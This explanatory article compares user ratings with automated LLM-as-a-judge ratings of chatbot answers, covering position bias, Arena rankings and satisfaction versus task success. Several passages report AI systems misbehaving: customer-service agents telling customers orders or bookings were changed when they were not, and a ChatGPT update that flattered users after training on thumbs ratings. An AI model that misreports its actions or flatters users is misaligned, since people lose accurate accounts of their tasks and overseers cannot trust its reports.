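# Human user ratings and automated model-based ratings of chatbot answers: how they compare and what their disagreement shows

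## How people and models rate chatbot answers

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer written requests. Most of these requests have no single correct answer. Two letters of complaint can both be acceptable and still differ in quality, so deciding which chatbot is better requires judgement. Developers and researchers get that judgement from people, mainly the chatbot's users, and from other language models prompted to grade the answers. A model used this way is an automated judge, and the research literature calls the method "LLM-as-a-judge". The method is cheap and fast, and most studies use it as a substitute for human opinion. How well it can replace human opinion depends partly on what information each kind of rater has.

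### One request, six ratings

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asks two chatbots of that period, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, about the norms of business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5's list includes bowing, business cards, dress, gifts and a few useful Japanese phrases. Vicuna-13B's list is about as long. It leaves out dress and language but explains that meetings are formal and that conversation can be indirect. The user might be an engineer who flies to Osaka on Monday.

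| Rating | Who gives it | What the rater has | What the rater lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user | One answer, and the reason for asking | The rival answer |
| Satisfaction score, 1–5 | The user | One answer or a whole conversation, and the reason for asking | The rival answer |
| Side-by-side vote | The user | Both answers, and the reason for asking | The chatbots' names |
| Expert's grade | An observer | The text, and knowledge of Japan | The engineer's situation |
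| Automated score | A language model | The request, one answer, written instructions | The engineer's situation and the rival answer |
| Automated comparison | A language model | The request, both answers, written instructions | The engineer's situation |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the simplest way for users to rate answers, but most users ignore them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns with a thumb, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. In the same sessions they counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a request, which suggests that far more people were unhappy than clicked. Users express satisfaction in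 the conversation even less often than dissatisfaction, because satisfied users often just leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages. Thumbs therefore come from a small, self-selected group, and other users might have rated the answers differently.

A satisfaction score has more steps than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but people use the steps differently, and one engineer may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore chose comparisons for their public voting site. There the engineer would type the question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side and pick the better one. If neither answer wins, the engineer can choose "tie" or "both are bad", and the vote counts as a draw either way. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A vote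 for Vicuna's list shows that the engineer preferred it to the other list, but not whether it was good.

### The user and the observer

Only the engineer knows that the trip is on Monday, that the hosts speak English, and that the company has already bought the gifts, and only the engineer will find out whether the advice worked. An expert on Japanese business customs who reads the exchange afterwards lacks this information, but can tell whether a firm handshake goes with a deep bow. A user may well be pleased with an answer that is subtly wrong, as Nam and colleagues point out, or annoyed by a correct one.

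Researchers often treat an observer's rating as if it were the user's. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for instance, three outside readers rated each conversation after being told to imagine themselves as the user. According to *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), researchers have largely not tested whether people can do this reliably from a transcript.

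In *Substance over Style* (2025), 31 people talked with five versions of a coaching chatbot and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on 19 statements. Three coaching experts and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rated the 155 transcripts. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. On usability, agreement with the users was 0.52 for the experts and 0.21 for the model. On the bond between coach and client, it was 0.48 and 0.16. The model came much closer to the experts on goal setting, a more factual matter (0.48 for the experts and 0.41 for the model), and both agreed poorly with the users on motivational interviewing (0.25 and 0.26). The comparison somewhat favors the experts because the study averaged their three ratings, which reduces noise. The model is also old by now. Still,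 even the experts agreed only moderately with the users, so part of the gap between the model and the users seems to come from rating the conversation as an observer and would remain with a better model.

An automated judge can miss a problem with an answer when it doesn't see the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using real conversations in which the user complained about an answer. A model rewrote each answer twice, once with the complaint in its prompt and once without. For the cases where only the first rewrite fixed the problem, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two rewrites without the complaint. It preferred the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases when a large model had done the rewriting and in 54% when a small one had. These percentages are uncertain, because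 another model decided which rewrites had fixed the problem, and its decisions matched a human check only weakly. In a cleaner version of the experiment, with errors the researchers had planted, the judge preferred the only correct answer in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively.

### How an automated judge works

Before automated judges, dialogue was usually scored with automatic metrics from machine translation and summarisation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in a reply also occur in a reference reply written by a person. This is reasonable for translation, where good versions of a sentence resemble each other, but good replies in conversation vary too much. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a friend suggests seeing a film. In the reference reply, the speaker declines and asks for something active.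 A chatbot reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing gets a BLEU score of zero, even though it is sensible.

Liu and colleagues also had 25 volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The best variant of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings on Twitter conversations, but only 0.04, or effectively none, on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so inconsistency among the volunteers does not explain BLEU's low correlations. In *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020), BLEU scores averaged over many replies also did not rank whole dialogue systems in the same order as people did.

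An automated judge needs no reference reply. Zheng and colleagues, who made the first systematic study of the method, wrote instructions to GPT-4 in plain English. In the prompt for a comparison, they told the model to act as an impartial judge and consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The request comes next, followed by the two answers, labelled A and B. The model must write a short explanation, then give a code for A, B or a tie. The prompt for a single score is almost the same, with one answer and a scale from 1 to 10. Where a question has a correct solution, the prompt can include it. In 2023, including it cut GPT-4's failures on 20 comparisons of maths answers from 14 to 3.

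Small choices in this set-up, such as the rating scale, change the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. People and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied between sets of questions.

Another choice is how to turn separate scores into a preference. If a judge gives both etiquette lists an 8, the result is a draw, possibly only because the scale is coarse. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might print, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used those probabilities to compute an average score for each answer. With GPT-4o on a nine-point scale, using only the most likely score produced draws on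 17% of pairs. In 72% of those draws, the answer with the higher average was the one people had preferred.

### Why each pair appears in both orders

GPT-4 judged whichever of the two etiquette lists came first to be more detailed, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. It cited the advice on dress and language when GPT-3.5's list came first, and the advice on titles and eye contact when Vicuna's did.

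Both people and models show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it in models, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and submitted each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and the first version of Claude for 24%. The test was hard, since even a person could not always have told the answers apart.

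Later models still show position bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that eight judges, rating chatbot answers that contained advertisements, changed their verdict in 31% of cases on average when the order of the answers was swapped. The most consistent judge did so in 24%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% to 76% for three small models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared summaries of news articles trimmed to equal length and found rates from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Their judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. The researchers suspect that position decides the verdict when the judge has little else to base it on. Consistent with this, disagreement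 between orders fell by 44–65% when the judge could answer "equal" and had to assess the summaries criterion by criterion. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and those models may have lower rates.

The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, is to run each comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and record anything else as a draw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as a standard rule, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-4 picked a different etiquette list in each order, so the pair is recorded as a draw even though neither verdict was a draw.

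The strict rule discards some information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) keeps more of it by scoring each verdict from +2 (the answer in the first slot is much better) to −2 (the answer in the second slot is much better), then separating the judge's real preference for Vicuna's list, *q*, from its preference for the first slot, *b*. The verdict is *q* + *b* when Vicuna's list comes first and −*q* + *b* after the swap, because only the preference for the list changes sign. Half the difference between the two verdicts is therefore *q*, and half their sum is *b*. If a judge returns +1 both times, *q* is 0 and the verdicts reflect only position. If it returns +2 and then 0, *q* is 1, a real preference that the strict rule would have recorded as a draw. The method assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal in size, and it becomes unreliable at the ends of the scale.

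### From votes to a ranking

A side-by-side vote concerns two answers. To rank whole chatbots from many such votes, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of chatbots A and B, the probability that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between strengths matter, since adding the same amount to every chatbot leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Leaderboards commonly stretch the numbers onto the scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

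P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's points − A's points) / 400))

For a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger chatbot should win about 64% of decided votes and lose 36%, even though a 100-point lead looks large on a leaderboard. The model also predicts results for chatbots that have not been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C in about 76% of decided votes. The basic formula doesn't account for draws, so whoever runs the ranking has to decide how to handle them. The formula works equally well on an automated judge's verdicts.

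### Why developers use both

Training a chatbot takes far more ratings than users will give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a run in which one model answered 1,204 health questions, over eight passes, and another scored the answers against written criteria. Developers turn to users to check whether such scores are meaningful. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes using an automated evaluator to train the model that answers questions in WeChat Search, then running an A/B test, in which some live users get the new model and others the old. After search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose, the developers released the new model fully.

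OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT. Before a release, the company runs automatic tests, has its own experts talk to the model, and tries it on a small number of users, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI also added the thumbs ratings as a reward in training an April 2025 update. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started flattering users, a problem the ratings had probably made worse.

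Automated judges can also understate an improvement. For the shopping assistant in *SkillChain* (2026), the judge's scores barely rose on one class of open-ended requests, but people who compared the old and new versions side by side strongly preferred the new one. A team with only the judge's scores might have dropped the change.

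## User satisfaction, task success and whether a model can predict either

Satisfaction is how content a person feels with an answer or a conversation when rating it. Developers often treat it as a sign that a chatbot works. But a satisfied user might have preferred a different answer, received a wrong one, or left with the task undone, and may later regret the conversation.

Preferring an answer means comparing it with another, while a user can be satisfied with an answer on its own. The engineer with the two etiquette lists could be happy with the first list and still choose the second after seeing it.

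An answer can be wrong without the user noticing, since users often ask because they can't check the answer themselves. In an example from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a student asks a chatbot tutor how many passes are made when eleven players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor works out that one player makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165. The right total is 330, but the conversation got a human rating of 10 out of 10.

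Task success depends on what happens outside the conversation. A customer can leave happy after an assistant apologises for a faulty kettle and promises a refund, even if the refund is never issued. In a similar case from Bodhwani and colleagues, a customer wants all pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple V-neck. The assistant says it has made both changes, but one order stays as it was. Human readers still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

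Later benefit is harder to measure because users usually rate an answer before they see its effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with the chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude scripted a user's romantic messages word for word. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users apparently rated the conversation down only when they noticed the harm. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, a developer who trains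 a model on these ratings may reward answers that users later regret, a risk related to the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often compare versions of a customer-service agent without involving customers. One language model plays the customer, the agent replies, and an automated judge scores the transcript. The company then releases the version with the higher average score. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested whether this procedure picks the agents that complete the most tasks.

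The researchers used τ²-bench, a set of simulated shop and airline tasks in which the agent changes a database through tool calls, or commands to other software. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the state the task required. A language model also grades some shop tasks, but its grade rarely changed the result. The researchers tested 25 agent configurations, each pairing a model from one of six providers with a randomness setting, and collected about 3,700 transcripts.

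Separately, three people read the same 150 transcripts and rated satisfaction from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages visible to the customer and were told to rate how it felt to be served. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.85. Ratings from two automated judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83. A team that validated its judge only against human satisfaction ratings would have accepted either one.

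The panel gave 40 conversations a satisfaction score of 5 or more, and the task had failed in 23 of them (57.5%). It had failed in 86 of all 150 conversations (57.3%), so 40 drawn at random would also have contained about 23 failures. The panel's ratings of helpfulness, clarity, respect and willingness to return predicted success no better. With only 40 conversations, the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 42% to 71%.

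The mix of conversations matters too. The 150 transcripts appear to come from 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than from the 25 agents. The researchers deliberately impaired four of the 12, for instance by cutting replies short. One version, which had to stop after six steps, completed no tasks, but the panel gave it an average of 4.6, higher than seven of the eight working versions. It scored well because each message read as helpful until the conversation broke off. Ordinary agents probably fail in more visible ways.

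The results for the 25 agents partly support this. An automated judge, playing an ordinary shopper, rated satisfaction with these agents from the visible messages. It rated some failed conversations as satisfying: 32.7% of the conversations with that rating had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success, though "little information" would fit both sets of results better.

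### What the tool calls add

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a second prompt, asking it to play a supervisor deciding whether the agent was fit for release. This prompt included the customer's goal and the tool calls, and told the model to put company policy and task resolution ahead of politeness. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, half the overall failure rate.

Another way to compare the prompts is by how often each scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Chance would give 50%. The shopper prompt did so 49% of the time and the supervisor prompt 73%.

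The likely reason is that an agent can tell a customer that a booking has changed when it hasn't, while the tool calls record what the agent did. In one airline conversation, the customer warmly thanked the agent for a rebooking that didn't meet the request. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 with the shopper prompt, but GPT-5.4 gave it 1 with the supervisor prompt. The two prompts differ in both instructions and evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But no instruction would have let a model check a database change that the shopper prompt didn't show.

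A judge can miss a failure even when it has the evidence. With the supervisor prompt, the judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, and to catch the failure the judge would have had to notice that one order was still unchanged.

### Good rankings and close contests

A judge that often misjudges single conversations can still rank agents well, because many of its errors cancel out when averaged. With the supervisor prompt, Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the database check did (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order). The agents were also easy to tell apart, with success rates from 28% to 87%. Even ratings from the shopper prompt favored the worse agent in only about 10% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points. Average satisfaction can therefore help compare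 agents even where single ratings are almost useless for judging individual conversations.

For those clearly unequal pairs, the supervisor prompt favoured the worse agent less than 1% of the time. For the 87 closer pairs, it favoured the worse agent 31% of the time (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%). Close pairs are common among good agents, and a developer choosing between two versions of one product will often face one.

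Part of that 31% may be due to the database check rather than the judge, because each agent's success rate has a standard error of three to six percentage points, and the check may have put some close pairs in the wrong order. Averaging four judges again produced 27 errors in 87 pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Letting the judge skip pairs when the gap between the two scores was within its sampling noise cut the error rate on the remaining pairs to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of all pairs.

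### Readers of simulated customers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customers in these conversations, playing six personalities that included a patient shopper, a rude one and an anxious one. The human panel were observers. Personality affected the shopper prompt's scores independently of task success. Agents completed equally many tasks for anxious and sceptical customers, but satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on the seven-point scale.

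A real customer couldn't inspect the shop's database either, so a rating given at the end of the chat might miss the same errors. But the customer eventually opens the parcel, and a rating given a week later could be very different.

The tutoring conversation about the passes comes from a second dataset, which Bodhwani and colleagues used to check their result. People had rated 31 of 50 maths conversations at 8 or more out of 10, and 12 of those 31 ended in a wrong answer. This confirms that people can be very satisfied with a wrong answer. But the researchers don't report how many of the 19 conversations rated below 8 also ended in one, so the result can't show whether satisfaction was any guide to correctness.

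### Predicting one user's satisfaction

Satisfaction is worth predicting for its own sake, since people avoid tools they dislike. The judges in *GAUGE* predicted it well when it was measured as the average impression of three observers. Predicting what one user thought of their own conversation is harder, because the judge may lack information about the user's goal, past ratings or preferences.

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, could predict user satisfaction. Thirteen professional annotators asked three chatbots for help with Microsoft's cloud service, then rated their satisfaction with each of 223 conversations from 1 to 4. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly how satisfied the user would be, its typical error was 0.90 points. Always guessing the average score would have given a smaller error of 0.82.

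The researchers then asked the model nine questions about each conversation. One was the original question about satisfaction, and the others concerned narrower matters such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. For every question they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. A small neural network turned these probabilities into a forecast of how a particular person would rate the conversation. The researchers had trained it on 741 ratings of simulated conversations, collected from a pool of annotators that included the same 13 people. The network gives a probability for each score from 1 to 4, and the prediction is the average:

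predicted score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄

For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 give a prediction of 2.8. Some of the network's weights are shared across all raters and others are specific to each rater, so the same conversation can get a high prediction for a generous rater and a low one for a strict rater.

This method cut the error to 0.42 and raised the correlation with users' ratings from 0.14 to 0.35. An error that small would normally go with a much higher correlation, so the researchers may have calculated the two figures over different groupings of the ratings. The correlation gives the more cautious estimate of how well the method predicts users' ratings. Both parts of the method mattered, since the correlation fell to 0.20 without the personal weights and to 0.21 with the satisfaction question alone.

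When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the user's own answers to the eight narrower questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The questions therefore covered much of what made these users satisfied, but GPT-3.5 couldn't answer them as the users did. Its answers on redundancy and conciseness had almost no relation to theirs.

A record of past ratings can supply some of this knowledge. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people in China, many of them students, had rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations. The tasks were planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. Five judges built on the small model Qwen3-8B had no information about the user, and their ratings correlated with the users' at only 0.13 to 0.21.

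The researchers then had the model write a memory of each user from that person's ratings on other kinds of task. The memory describes how often the user gives each score, what separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for that person, and which formats the user prefers. The judge reads it before scoring a new reply. A correction then keeps the judge's ordering of the replies but adjusts the scores to match how often the user gives each one. If the user gave a 5 to 30% of earlier replies, roughly the top 30% of the new ones get a 5. With the memory and the correction, the correlation reached 0.36.

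Much of that gain may come from knowing how generously a person rates. A much simpler method, which reused the user's earlier scores, reached 0.33. But it was considerably worse at finding replies that had disappointed the user, because the judge needed to consider the reply itself to find those. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 with the same memory on a subset of 20 users. The experiment didn't include the largest models, which might do better.

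More context doesn't always help. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. The tool infers a researcher's profile from papers they choose, suggests ways to adapt a report, and then writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists tried it on their own questions and made 1,044 judgements of the profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied in 73% of cases.

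Earlier, an automated judge assessing suggestions for simulated users had preferred the tailored ones to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But five real users of an early version liked the two kinds about equally. The interviews also revealed nine common faults that the researchers' automatic measures had missed. For example, some suggestions narrowed the search too much, and some profiles treated a habit from one paper as a general trait.

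Balepur and colleagues then gave four language models the material the users had seen, a definition of each fault and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. The test set contained two liked items for every disliked one, so always answering "satisfied" would be right about two-thirds of the time. No model did significantly better than that. The test was hard because one of the two liked items closely resembled the disliked one in style, and the researchers acknowledge that a different prompt or a model trained on more ratings might succeed. Some of the users' reasons would be hard to infer from any text. For example, users rejected some suggestions because they doubted the tool could carry them out, and found some statements in their profiles true but unimportant.

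Models may predict average satisfaction across many users better than they predict an individual's. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study quoted by National Review, reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than others on both an automated satisfaction measure and users' direct feedback. But according to a Thoughtful Technologist blog post about the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators' agreement on the quality of single conversations was only 0.13 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

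### Who presses the thumbs

The people in these experiments had agreed to rate the answers, whereas users of an ordinary product choose whether to do so. The Google developers rarely used the thumb ratings, probably because they didn't want to interrupt their work, as Nam and colleagues suggest. Unhappy users may have more reason to react. In the developers' follow-up messages, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

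Even a small difference in willingness to click can distort the result badly. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, *u* the share of satisfied users who click, and *d* the share of dissatisfied users who click. If everyone clicks the thumb that matches their opinion, then

share of thumbs-up = *s* × *u* / (*s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up while 5% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down. The chatbot then receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users are satisfied.

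Collecting more clicks won't solve the problem, because the same 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down would appear if only 44% of users were satisfied and 1.8% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside information about who clicks, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, measured the distortion in a simulation. They took a public set of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated clicks that depended on the topic and on whether the answer was good. The plain average of the thumbs ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction that used rough prior knowledge of click rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. The researchers, who work at Cisco,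 also cite their own earlier work on a real product, where 34% of the feedback was positive but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. That estimate depends on the correction being right.

The group of people who leave ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of Claude's thumbs data during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether such conversations had become more common or different users had started leaving feedback. As models improve, fewer people have obvious failures to report, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same.

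## Side-by-side votes and the people who cast them

The users who leave thumbs ratings are a self-selected group, and so are the people who visit a website to compare chatbots. Their side-by-side votes show which answer they preferred, but not whether it was good or how much better it was.

If the engineer preparing for Osaka picks the second etiquette list, the vote counts the same whether that list was a little clearer or the other one contained a serious mistake. The vote also doesn't show the engineer's reason, which could be the advice on indirect conversation or just the shorter paragraphs.

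Collecting more votes only partly helps. Even if 90% of voters prefer one chatbot to another, the difference in quality may be small, because a slight improvement that almost everyone notices can win as many votes as a large one.

### Voting on Arena

The best-known site for such votes is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley. Visitors who can't choose between the first two answers can keep chatting until they have a favourite. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the chatbots' names are hidden count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like. Frequent voters therefore have much more influence on the ranking.

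Arena doesn't choose its voters, and in January 2024, when the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average one had 1.3 turns, so most voters were judging a chatbot on a single answer. The researchers also tested a filter for careless voters on 50 people, half of whom had sent repetitive or meaningless requests. It caught 13 of those 25 and wrongly flagged one of the other 25.

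The site has since grown to more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, a 2026 post by Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue has reached an annual rate of $100 million, more than three times the December figure. The money comes from companies that buy detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to models, including AI developers whose models Arena ranks. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of the votes, so outsiders can check its calculations but not the votes it keeps private.

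Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that since March 2026 the site has also turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single chatbot into comparisons, and that these votes have counted since May. They tend to involve longer and harder requests, and they include no draws because Arena drops any comparison that the user skips. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose chatbot they had just been using. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from its rankings for text, vision, search and documents.

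The top places are very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for the week of November 16–22, 2026, with 1,527 points, and the tenth-placed model with 1,501. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point lead means the leader should win about 54% of decided votes. Places seven to ten were within two points of one another, so their order meant almost nothing.

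### Private tests and Llama 4

When scores are this close, a company can gain several places from a small advantage. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices gave large companies such an advantage. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. A company can enter several versions, see how each one scores, and release only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March of that year.

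Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by chance, and the highest score is the most likely to be one of them. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

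LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will still choose the higher one. LMArena's better argument is that the gain from a lucky score is temporary, because new votes after a model's release pull the score back towards its true level. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero later.

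The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena also objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. Arena's lower figure seems more plausible as the gain from luck alone. Even so, 11 extra points would have moved the seventh-placed model to third in the November 2026 ranking.

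If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one produces a lasting gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find the model that people like best. But a version chosen to please Arena's voters may not suit other users or other tasks. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As Arena replied, an automated judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have won more human votes.

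The version of Llama 4 that Arena's voters rated wasn't the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena gave some companies far more potential training data than others. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The researchers also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

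Arena has since adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for. Under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena publishes a list of retired models and treats a score that includes votes from before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several versions privately without publishing every score. The researchers had wanted Arena to publish all scores and to limit each company to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time.

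### Recruiting the voters

Fairer rules wouldn't change who votes. Arena's volunteers may differ from the public in age, interests and experience with chatbots, although Angelopoulos writes that voting allows Arena to "represent people". Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited participants for the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, to compare groups of voters. All three work at Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

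The researchers paid 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom £9 an hour to take part in the study, which covered 28 models. They recruited from 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, such as Americans aged 18–34 or British Labour supporters. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. A language model checked messages for carelessness, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants.

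Participants then answered five questions, choosing one model or a draw each time:

- Which handled the task better and reasoned more soundly?
- Which communicated better, for instance in its tone and level of detail?
- Which conversation flowed and adapted more smoothly?
- Which was better on trust, ethics and safety?
- Which was better overall?

The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers merged the qualities into four broader questions.

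To calculate the ranking, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to include draws. Each model has an overall strength, plus adjustments for how much each age group, ethnic group and political group likes it compared with the average. The final strength takes account of how large these groups are in the population:

population strength = overall strength + (*a* + *e* + *p*) / √3

*a* is the model's average age adjustment, with each age group weighted by its share of the census population, and *e* and *p* are the corresponding averages for ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. If a model's adjustments are +0.4 among the young, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.4 among older people, and these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, then *a* is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. The model loses a little because older people,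 who like it less, outnumber the young. The result doesn't depend on how many people of each age took part.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The other models' ranks depended more on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth.

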